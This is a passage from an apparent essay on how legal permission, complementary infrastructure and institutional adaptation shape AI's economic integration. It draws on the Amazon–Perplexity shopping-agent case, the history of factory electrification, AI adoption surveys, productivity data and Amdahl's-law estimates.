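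Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, says interested parties want the office to examine liability, unlicensed practice and whether insurers will pay, among other subjects.

### Legal advice without a lawyer

Every American state forbids the *unauthorised practice of law*, which usually means giving legal advice or representing someone in court without a licence. The rule does not cover general information, so a website may explain how much notice a landlord has to give. Telling a particular tenant that her notice is invalid, and what to file in reply, is usually advice. States differ on what counts as advice, and chatbots can easily give it because people describe their own situation and ask what to do.

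There is good reason for caution. Courts have repeatedly fined lawyers who filed documents citing cases that an AI system had invented. DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", paid $193,000 to settle a Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had never tested whether its service was as good as a human lawyer. DoNotPay's software really did lack the ability, and the complaint would have been much weaker if the company had tested the software and it had passed.

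The licensing rule is different because it also restricts competent people. Upsolve, a New York nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to help people answer debt lawsuits with a simple standard form. A federal judge stopped the state from enforcing the rule against them in 2022, but an appeals court overturned that order in 2025. If trained human volunteers cannot count on an exemption for a simple form, an AI system will not get one just by becoming more accurate. Changing the rules would help. In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court began an experiment that lets approved companies offer legal services in ways the ordinary rules forbid.

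People already use chatbots in lawsuits without waiting for permission. Anyone may represent themselves in court, and nothing stops them from asking a chatbot for help. Narayanan says that AI has made lawsuits much easier to file, which means more work for lawyers. In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman reopen a dispute she had already settled. If courts accept that argument, the rule against unlicensed practice will start to restrict chatbots that many people already use.

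An AI system can therefore do a good deal of legal work for someone who represents herself, but it can't sign a filing as her lawyer. This restriction limits its effect on the legal profession more than on the public.

### The other two thirds of software work

Software engineers need no licence, so law explains very little about how far AI agents have taken over their work. Narayanan divides that work into three layers:

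- **Deciding** what to build, which includes understanding customers, planning and writing a specification.
- **Executing** the plan, which means writing and debugging the code.
- **Delivering** the result, which includes testing, fitting the program into the customer's systems, maintaining it, and understanding it well enough to answer for it.

He estimates that executing was "maybe one-third" of the work before agents arrived. Suppose a project takes twelve weeks, four of them for coding. If coding becomes instant, the project still takes eight weeks, so it goes 1.5 times as fast. The general rule, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

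speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. With p at one third, coding ten times as fast gives a speed-up of 1.43, and no value of s gives more than 1.5.

The limit depends entirely on the other eight weeks. If agents also halved those, the project would take four weeks, three times as fast as before. Narayanan says the outer layers are not shrinking and may be growing, since more code means more to check. Data from 2025 supports him. Faros AI, which measures engineering teams' work, found that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes into their programs, but the time spent reviewing changes rose by 91%.

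Agents have since begun to do some of the delivery work. In March 2026 Anthropic released a tool in which several agents review each proposed change for faults. The company said that its engineers were producing about three times as much code as a year earlier and that review had become a bottleneck. With the tool, the share of changes that received substantial comments rose from 16% to 54%. The agent that got its app through Apple's review was also doing delivery work, though for a very simple product.

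Anthropic leaves the decision to approve changes to a person instead of its tool. The company could presumably let agents approve changes now, since no regulator is involved. It keeps a person in that role because somebody has to answer for a faulty release, and because agents still make mistakes that people catch. As agents become more reliable, firms will have less reason to pay for human review.

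There is less evidence about deciding what to build. Agents write specifications and plans when asked, but customers often do not know what they want until they see a version that is wrong. A good engineer finds out what they want by talking to them, and a system could acquire that ability. Choosing what a company should sell is closer to a form of authority, which its owners may want to keep even if they have an excellent adviser. So in software, where permission matters least, most of the work left to people either requires an ability that agents lack or is a decision that people prefer to make themselves.

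### Agents at the checkout

Most websites are designed for human users. They set puzzles meant to keep software out, send codes to a phone, and ask for a card in the shopper's own name. A capable agent can get past many of these obstacles, but the owner may have set a puzzle because they do not want agents on the site, and solving it does not give an agent permission to be there.

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things for her. Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting publicly over the agent since November 2025, as Campbell notes in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026). Amazon sued. In March 2026 a judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site, and in August an appeals court overturned the ban, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on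 Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026).

Amazon had relied on laws against computer hacking, which forbid access without authorisation. The appeals court held that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's site through the agent, as Rijo explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). Amazon was therefore unlikely to win on that claim, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

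Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The ruling concerned only the temporary ban. The lawsuit was still going on in August, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026).

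Amazon has a fair point about security, since an agent misled by a malicious web page might spend a customer's money, though this risk would shrink as agents became harder to fool. Amazon also earns a great deal from advertisements, which an agent can ignore. That concern would grow as agents improved, because they would be even less likely to buy something just because a seller had paid to put it at the top of the page.

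Meanwhile, companies are building the payment infrastructure that agents have lacked. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard both announced ways for an agent to pay with its own credential, within limits that the cardholder sets. Google published a protocol in which a shopper signs a digital instruction, such as to buy two concert tickets for up to $200, which the shop and the bank can check in a later dispute. An agent could have designed such a scheme, but the scheme is useful only once banks and shops adopt it.

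### Which obstacles fall as the software improves

| Obstacle | Kind | Would better software remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that pass stopped school buses | Ability | Yes |
| Detailed street maps | Complement | Perhaps, if cars learn to drive without them |
| New York's requirement for a driver | Permission | No |
| Years of evidence about a new drug | Complement | Partly, if simulations become accurate enough |
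| Medical records that Doctronic cannot see | Complement | No |
| A doctor's approval of each renewal in Utah | Permission | Probably, since good results lead to the next phase |
| Licences for giving legal advice | Permission | No |
| Finding out what a software customer wants | Ability | Yes |
| Payment systems designed for people | Complement | Only in part, since banks and shops must adopt new ones |
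| Amazon's objection to shopping agents | Permission | Only as far as it concerns security |

Only some of the refusals of permission depend on how well a system performs. Under California's permits and Utah's three phases, a company can earn more freedom by performing well, and California took that freedom away from Cruise when its car performed badly. These rules in effect measure reliability, which Narayanan's team found to be improving slowly. Counting them as purely institutional obstacles would exaggerate the case for the joint view, because better software would remove much of the reason for them. New York's driver requirement and the licensing of lawyers would apply unchanged even to a perfect system, so they are much better evidence that a system's economic role depends on its surroundings.

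Defendants who represent themselves and shoppers with Amazon accounts can use AI on their own authority, much as doctors consult ChatGPT under their own licences. People began using AI for legal advice and shopping before the rules addressed it, and the courts are now deciding how to respond. A driverless taxi cannot get onto the road this way, because any driving licence the passenger holds does not cover a car she isn't driving.

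## How fast economies adapt to a new technology

Even when a system is capable and the law allows its use, people still have to reorganise their work around it. A lawyer can consult a chatbot under her own licence without breaking any rule, but she may gain little if her firm still bills, checks and assigns work as it did before. Economic historians have studied how long this reorganisation took with earlier technologies, especially the electric motor.

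### Four stages

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use *invention* for new AI methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* for the products that developers build with them. *Adoption* is the decision to use a product. *Adaptation* is all the changes people then make to get more value from it, including changes to jobs, buildings, habits and laws.

Suppose researchers invent a better kind of language model, and a company uses it to build a tool that reads contracts. A law firm adopts the tool when it buys a subscription. The firm adapts when it stops hiring ten trainees a year to read contracts, charges by the contract instead of by the hour, and decides who is responsible when the tool misses a clause.

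Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. On the system view, AGI could exist after the second stage, but if the charter definition describes an economy, AGI could not exist until the fourth.

### From shafts to wires

Until the late nineteenth century, one steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned metal shafts that ran the length of the ceiling on each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. The shafts turned all day no matter how few machines were running, and a broken shaft could stop every machine in the room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

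At first, factory owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. In 1895 a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found one motor in the basement driving 1,200 looms through the old system. The mill could draw its power from a dam upriver, but the work on the factory floor had not changed.

Later, under *group drive*, several motors each turned a short shaft that powered a cluster of machines. The large gains came with *unit drive*, which gave every machine its own motor, powered through a wire. Ceilings no longer had to carry heavy shafts, so companies could build light, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order in which materials moved. They could also shut one department for repairs while the others kept working.

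In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why American productivity was hardly growing in the 1980s even though firms were spending heavily on computers. He argued that an observer in 1900 could have made a similar complaint about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. Manufacturing productivity did not respond strongly until the 1920s, some forty years after the first central power stations opened in 1881.

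The table combines David's figure for 1899, later shares from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), and an index of output per hour from Devine.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour in manufacturing (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 |

Most of the growth in output per hour came after factories had made most of their switch to electricity. In the twenty years when electricity went from almost nothing to half of factory power, output per hour rose by 28%. It rose by 72% in the next ten years, although electricity's share grew much less.

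The delay was mostly reasonable. Owners had steam-driven plants that still worked, and scrapping them made no sense. Architects and engineers had to learn, one site at a time, how to design the new factories. Electricity from central stations became much cheaper only after about 1914, partly because individual towns no longer controlled the utilities, which could then build regional networks. In the meantime, many owners added motors to their old shafting, which gave them more equipment without much more output. In Devine's figures, output per unit of capital fell by about half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in the following decade.

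The boom had other causes besides electricity. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe had ended, and that industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. David's comparison of industries links only about half of the acceleration in productivity growth to electric motors. The case shows that rebuilt factories gained far more from motors than unchanged ones, but it is weaker evidence that any new technology needs forty years.

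The example of the electric motor also gives each side of the AGI dispute some support. The same motor was worth much more in one building than in another, as the joint view would suggest, but its horsepower was the same in both. An engineer in 1899 could have measured that horsepower without being able to predict the motor's effect on the economy.

David warned against taking the comparison between dynamos and computers too literally. Designing a good way for people to work with computers was harder than wiring a building. A company's files and procedures also don't wear out like a steam engine, so the company has no deadline for replacing them. He later defended the comparison against sceptics who thought electrification and computing had little in common.

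### The productivity J-curve

Statisticians can easily miss the cost of reorganisation. When a company buys a machine, the national accounts record an investment. When its employees spend a year working out how to use the machine, they also produce something of lasting value, but the accounts mostly leave it out because nobody sells it.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how a new technology affects measured productivity. In the early years, official figures understate productivity growth because they count the time employees spend creating new working arrangements but not the arrangements themselves. Later, the arrangements start to raise output, and the figures overstate growth because they count the extra output but not the hidden investment behind it. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

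Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. It buys an AI system, and for two years ten employees stop their usual work to rewrite procedures, sort files and train colleagues. After that, the ten return to their usual work, and each of the 100 employees produces $120,000 worth of goods a year.

| Year | Employees producing goods | Employees reorganising | Recorded output per employee | Output per employee, with reorganisation counted |
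|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |

The firm's recorded productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 33%. If the reorganising is worth as much as the goods those ten people would otherwise have made, its actual productivity stays level and then rises by 20%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated these hidden investments for computer hardware and software in the United States, and concluded that by the end of 2017 the country's productivity was 15.9% higher than the official measure. They compared output with labour and capital together, while the example above uses labour alone.

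The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss a technology because of a few flat years, but people can also use it to excuse almost any disappointing figure. If the ten employees had wasted their two years, the reorganisation would have been worth nothing and the recorded fall would have been correct. Nobody could have told the difference from the accounts in year three, because only the later gain distinguishes an investment from wasted time.

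### Shorter waits for newer technologies

Later technologies have generally spread faster than electricity did. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, but they adopted newer technologies sooner.

One delay in adopting a technology is the time it takes to reach a country. Chatbots almost eliminated this delay, because in most of the world anybody with an internet connection could open an account as soon as the product appeared. Another delay is the time people take to learn how to use the technology. American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s but spent decades learning how to arrange a building around them. Faster arrival does not show that this second delay has become shorter.

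### Who counts as a user of AI

The United States Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Every two weeks it sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses. It has changed the AI question twice, and Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, prints all three versions:

- From September 2023, the bureau asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks in "producing goods or services".
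- From November 2025, it asked about use in "any of its business functions", which also covers a bookkeeper or a marketing department.
- From 19 October 2026, it asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", because a presidential order had renamed the technology.

The share of firms answering yes to the first question rose from 3.7% to about 10% in two years. It was about 17% as soon as the bureau broadened the question, so much of the apparent jump came from the wording. The share answering yes to the second, broader question rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to the bureau's figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

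The first two surveys that asked about "Super Intelligence" gave 24.2% and 25.0%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that more firms also answered "do not know". The small dip in October may therefore reflect confusion among respondents rather than a loss of interest in AI.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025. A hairdresser and a supermarket chain each count as one firm in that figure. The firms that used AI employed 32% of workers. The share of workers who used AI themselves may have been lower, because a firm could answer yes if only one person in its marketing department used it.

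Other surveys differ in their questions and respondents. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a note from the San Francisco Fed, compares the Census figures with a survey of individuals about generative AI, which produces text or images. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich 2026) compares a survey by the consultancy McKinsey with payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending.

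| Measure | Who is in it | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey | US firms with employees | Any business function, last two weeks | 24.6%, early October 2026 |
| Survey in Allen | Individuals in the US | Generative AI for work | About 41%, November 2025 |
| Ramp's payment records | US businesses in Ramp's sample | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
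| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69%, published February 2026 |
| McKinsey survey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90%, May–June 2026 |

These results are compatible. Individuals can use a chatbot at work without their employer buying or even knowing about it. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, and large organisations have many functions in which somebody might use AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), published by the St. Louis Fed, describes Ramp's result as the share of "all businesses", which seems wrong because Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms. The Census figure is the best of the five for American firms as a whole, though it doesn't measure how much any firm uses AI.

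Firms have recently been fairly good at predicting their own use of AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that around 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use at the end of June was in line with this. TechInformed reports a similar comparison by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis: in late 2025 just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. If AI were entering offices much faster than managers could plan for, their predictions would probably be too low, and this may have begun to happen. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20% and 23% of firms in the surveys up to May expected to use AI within six months, and that by November the figure was 25%.

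### Hours and depth

A firm counts as an AI user whether one manager drafts an email with AI or AI agents handle half its accounts. Figures for time spent using AI are scarcer and much lower than figures for adoption. More than two thirds of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. That is under 4% of a forty-hour week, and most executives probably work longer. It is close to the upper end of Narayanan and Kapoor's range for American workers in 2024, which is 3.5% of working hours.

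However, hours are becoming a poorer measure, because a person who spends two minutes instructing an agent may get back work that would have taken her all day. For this kind of use, a better measure would be how much of the firm's finished work came from agents.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) comes closer to measuring how deeply organisations use AI, drawing on the McKinsey survey. Among respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling up its use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. In smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Large organisations may have moved faster because they have staff whose whole job is to install such tools, although small ones have fewer old systems and committees to slow them down.

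Census figures for October 2026 show that use decreased steadily as firms got smaller, from an average of 40.7% in firms with at least 250 employees to 21.1% in firms with five to nine, but was slightly higher, at 23.3%, in firms with one to four. Perhaps a business is easier to reorganise when its owner does most of the work.

### Productivity

American output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (8 December 2026). This was the fastest quarterly growth since 2020. Output rose while total hours worked stayed the same.

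Quarterly productivity figures fluctuate, so this number is weak evidence that AI is raising productivity. *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported in November that the bureau's first estimate for the same quarter was 3.6%. Growth in the second quarter was only 2.1%. Compared with a year earlier, productivity was up 2.4%.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
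|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Growth has clearly improved since the 2010s and is now slightly above its long-run average. But the improvement began three years before ChatGPT appeared and spans the upheaval of the pandemic, so AI can't explain all of it. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year.

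A rough calculation suggests that AI's effect on productivity would be hard to detect. Suppose people use AI for 4% of their working hours and get 20% more done in those hours. Output per hour across the economy would then be 0.8% higher, or less than 0.3 points a year if the gain built up over three years. The bureau revised its estimate of productivity growth over the past year by about that much, from the 2.1% first reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%.

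When Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about AI, about nine in ten reported that it had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Their answers predate the models of the second half of 2026, and executives may be no better than statisticians at detecting a gain of 1%.

### Jobs

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the results of two rounds of a Census Bureau survey that asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the round that ended in February 2026, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, the answers were almost the same. Information, which includes software and publishing, was the only sector where fewer than 92% reported no change.

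This is good evidence that AI had not caused mass dismissals by early 2026, but poor evidence about particular occupations, because a firm that hired three salespeople and stopped recruiting junior programmers could truthfully report no change.

Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to employment in less exposed ones. Older workers in the most exposed occupations had mostly kept their jobs. A slump in technology hiring after the pandemic may account for part of the fall, although the economists tried to rule out causes that affected whole firms. By hiring fewer beginners, employers can change an occupation a great deal over ten years without dismissing anyone.

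Total hiring has also been weak. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that American employers added an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, even though output grew strongly, and that employment fell in November. Higher productivity could explain the weak hiring, since firms that get more from each hour of work need fewer new workers. Neither the job figures nor the productivity figures show whether AI was responsible.

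### Small teams in large companies

Ethan Mollick, the business professor who called o3 "jagged AGI", offers a possible reason why large gains might not appear in company results. In *The Organizational AI Gap* (November 2026), he writes that executives at companies that have adopted AI aggressively keep telling him that a few small teams have become ten to a hundred times more productive than a year earlier. In almost every company, they say, these teams of two or three people finish projects that used to occupy dozens of people for months. The executives report that this has led to infighting and confusion about how to coordinate work rather than a company-wide boom.

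Mollick is passing on what executives told him, and he does not say how they measured a hundredfold gain. He also has a new book about working with AI, and the executives come from companies that were unusually keen on AI.

The account is still plausible, and some arithmetic supports it. Suppose a company of 10,000 people has five such teams of three, each ten times as productive as before. They add the work of 135 people, or about 1.4% of the company's output, and only if the rest of the company can approve, sell and maintain what they make. If the teams were a hundred times as productive, the gain would be about 15%, which shareholders would surely notice. The higher figure therefore probably describes a few projects rather than all of the teams' work.

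Mollick's explanation is that people still use AI individually. A company that gives 10,000 people a powerful assistant has "10,000 private AI accounts" and no advantage as an organisation. Such a company resembles the mill at Taftville, which put a new motor in the basement but kept the old shafts.

A different problem with making AI a member of a team is that it can miss unwritten rules. Mollick describes a study in which Google researchers placed an agent on more than 20 real teams for five months. It did a lot of useful work, but it also posted a link to an unfinished poster before the poster's owner wanted anyone to see it, and it bothered senior people about minor matters. A person would have learned these rules within weeks without being told. Better software might supply this missing ability, but the company has to decide what an agent's role on the team should be and whose instructions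 it should follow.

### Two ways to read the figures

According to one reading, AI is following the pattern of electricity in America between 1899 and 1919. Many firms have bought it, few have rebuilt their work around it, and national productivity has changed only a little. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that the process will take decades. David points out that files and procedures never wear out and so never force a redesign, which would make AI's adoption even slower.

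The other reading is that AI will spread much faster than electricity, for three reasons:

- **It needs no new wiring.** Someone has to build the data centres, but a customer needs only a computer and a login. A factory owner in 1900 needed motors, cables and eventually a new building.
- **People can instruct it in words.** David thought the difficulty of designing ways for people to use computers would slow them down. Language models remove much of that difficulty.
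- **It can help to install itself.** An electric motor could not redesign a factory, while an agent can write the program that connects it to a company's old software. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because AI coding tools let it build its own.

The early spread of AI favours the second reading. Electric motors supplied under 5% of factory power eighteen years after the first power stations. AI reached roughly the same share of working hours a little over three years after ChatGPT appeared, since the executives' 1.5 hours a week comes to under 4%. About 41% of individuals in Allen's survey used generative AI for work at the three-year mark, but that figure includes anyone who used it at all, so working hours would be a fairer match for the share of factory power. AI has spread much faster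 than electricity did, but its adoption is still at an early stage.

The figures distinguish the readings less well after that, because both predict rising use, shallow use in most firms and small effects on national productivity at this stage. The readings differ on how long firms will take to reorganise, which figures for use, hours and output do not measure. The reasons for expecting speed are strongest for adoption and for technical work, such as connecting two databases, which an agent can do in an afternoon. They are weaker for reorganisation because an agent can't settle which department should lose its budget when three people can do that department's job.

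Better evidence would come from following two groups of firms over several years, one that only gave its employees AI accounts and one that also redesigned its jobs. If the firms that redesigned jobs pulled far ahead within a year or two, and competitors quickly copied them, economies would be adapting to AI faster than they did to earlier technologies. This will take longer to appear in the national figures, partly because they describe the recent past. GPT-6 Astra reached a limited set of organisations in the last month of the third quarter, so almost none of that quarter's growth can have come from it.

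## What each view implies for forecasts of economic integration

Someone who asks when AGI will arrive may want any of at least three dates. In accountancy, for example, they would be:

- The *test date*, when a system passes stated tests, such as the exams that accountants sit.
- The *ability date*, when a system could do accountants' whole jobs if firms gave it their records and the law let it sign the results.
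- The *integration date*, when AI actually does most of the accounting.

People who hold the system view count the test date or the ability date as the arrival of AGI, while those who hold the joint view count only the integration date. Byrnes and others who expect AGI to do its own adapting think integration will follow soon after ability. Integration could also come before ability, because firms could make their bookkeeping so uniform that a mediocre system did most of it.

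### Two questions, sixty-nine years apart

The best-known survey of AI researchers is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows how easily these dates are confused. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people in autumn 2023 who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

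Both questions included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", so these dates are estimates of when machines will be able to do the work, and the 69 years between them don't measure how long adoption takes. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations.

Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the gap but don't know which are right. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about specific jobs may have made people more cautious. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or considered adoption despite being told not to.

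The last suggestion is plausible, since "surgeon" brings hospitals and licences to mind and "task" does not. If it is right, the survey accidentally measured something between the ability date and the integration date. But wording alone can change these forecasts substantially. The 50% date for tasks was 17 years away when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when they were given years and asked for probabilities.

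The gap appeared in more than one survey. In 2016, the 352 researchers surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put the full automation of labour 122 years away, far later than the automation of all tasks.

In one of the 2023 forecasts, respondents thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes how AI took three years. So the forecast of 2047 may well be too late for mental work, though respondents also had to consider jobs such as wiring a house.

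Neither question matches OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform people at *most* valuable work, not all of it. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), came closer. It asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks came from an official American database, and respondents were told to ignore any that law or culture reserved for humans. This is Togelius's frozen list of tasks, and it isolates the ability date fairly well.

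Newer surveys ask more about effects. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median expert on a panel regularly surveyed about AI expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". This is a forecast about integration, though a rather vague one.

### What would settle a forecast

A good forecasting question includes from the start the criteria for settling it. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a long-running question about when someone will announce the first general AI system. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI experts, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public about AI and the economy.

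| Question | What settles it | Date it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: first general AI system | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with expert questioners, assembles a complicated model car, averages 90% on a broad academic test and solves 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Test |
| Karger and colleagues: AI progress by 2030 | Experts judge whether a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" description best fits what AI can do | Ability |
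| Karger and colleagues: the US economy in 2030 and 2050 | Statistics such as growth in output and the share of adults in the labour force | Integration, indirectly |

Under the Metaculus terms, a system that had proved famous theorems would still fail if no robot could assemble the model car. The tests also don't require a system to run an office for a week, so one that passed might be unable to do it.

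The questions about progress by 2030 suit the ability date better. In the "rapid" description, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI does the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Karger and colleagues also told participants that regulation, social norms or integration problems might delay AI's use.

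The description of the "rapid" scenario still depends partly on AI's surroundings. In that scenario, AI can write a prize-worthy book and negotiate its contract, which requires a publisher willing to negotiate with a machine. The judges will also have to decide which description fits best if AI is superhuman at mathematics but clumsy in a kitchen.

Economic statistics are easier to check but harder to interpret, because immigration or a tax cut can also raise output, and an ageing population can also shrink the labour force. A more direct measure would be the share of 2025's accounting tasks that AI does in a given year, but no statistical office regularly publishes such a figure.

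### How much of the adapting AI can do

The time between ability and integration depends on how long people would need to adapt and how much AI can help. Suppose that adapting would take A years without AI's help, and that AI can do a share s of it k times as fast. Then

time left = A × [(1 − s) + s/k].

This is another form of Amdahl's law. The figures below are an illustration, not an estimate, and set A at 20 years.

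| Share AI can speed up (s) | Twice as fast (k = 2) | Ten times (k = 10) | A hundred times (k = 100) | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17.5 years | 15.5 years | 15.1 years | 15 years |
| 0.5 | 15 years | 11 years | 10.1 years | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 11 years | 3.8 years | 2.2 years | 2 years |

Once k is large, s matters much more than k. With s at 0.5, raising k from 10 to 100 saves less than a year, while raising s from 0.5 to 0.6 with k at 10 saves almost two years.

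For the small bank that wants an AI loan officer, s includes reading the files and connecting the old software, but little of the time the bank spends waiting for borrowers to repay. A forecast for the bank should therefore hardly change on news that next year's model will think ten times faster, but should change a lot on news that regulators will accept tests on old loans.

Nobody knows with much confidence how long institutions will take to adapt to AI. Cowen says that we have no good answer, but calls the idea that they will be rebuilt around AI in a year or two "very, very, very wrong". The time also depends on who is adapting, because a new organisation built around AI agents has no old departments to reorganise. Cowen mentions a think tank that advertised for one person who, with AI agents, would do the work of a whole think tank.

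The formula assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. If a bank's programmers and its regulator work at the same time, and the regulator takes longer, faster programming saves no time. The formula also handles bans badly, because a ban has no typical length. If a legislature has a one-in-ten chance of lifting a ban each year, there is about an even chance that it will do so within seven years, however fast the AI is.

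### What to do before the system arrives

People can start adapting before a capable system exists. Keep A at 20 years, s at 0.5 and k at 10, so that ten years of the adapting are of a kind AI can speed up and the other ten are not. If people start five years before the ability date, the benefit depends on what they do first:

| Use of the five years | Time left after the ability date |
|---|---|
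| No early start | 11 years |
| Only work that AI could later speed up | 10.5 years |
| An equal mixture | 8.25 years |
| Only steps that AI cannot speed up | 6 years |

A hospital that spends five years connecting its databases by hand gains little from starting early, because AI would later have done the same work in six months. The hospital would do better to settle who is liable for an AI system's mistakes.

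An early start also makes the ability date matter less. Suppose people spend all the time before that date on steps that AI can't speed up. If the date is five years away, five years of slow steps and one year of fast work will remain, so integration comes after 11 years. If it is eight years away, three fewer years of slow steps will remain, so integration still comes after 11 years. This is the strongest form of Narayanan's claim that capability does not hold back AI's economic potential.

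If, by contrast, nobody can begin until the system exists, the same two ability dates give integration after 16 and 19 years, so the three-year delay in ability delays integration by the full three years. Real cases will mostly fall between these extremes. For example, a regulator can write licensing rules in advance but can't examine a system's safety record before the system exists.

### Why a single date for the economy misleads

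In a hypothetical economy with two sectors, adapting would take each sector 20 years (A) without any speedup, but part of that time can be cut by a factor of 10 (k). In offices, that part is 90% of the total (s = 0.9), so adapting takes 3.8 years. In hospitals and building sites, it is only 10% (s = 0.1), so adapting takes 18.2 years. The average is 11 years, but neither sector finishes adapting around year 11.

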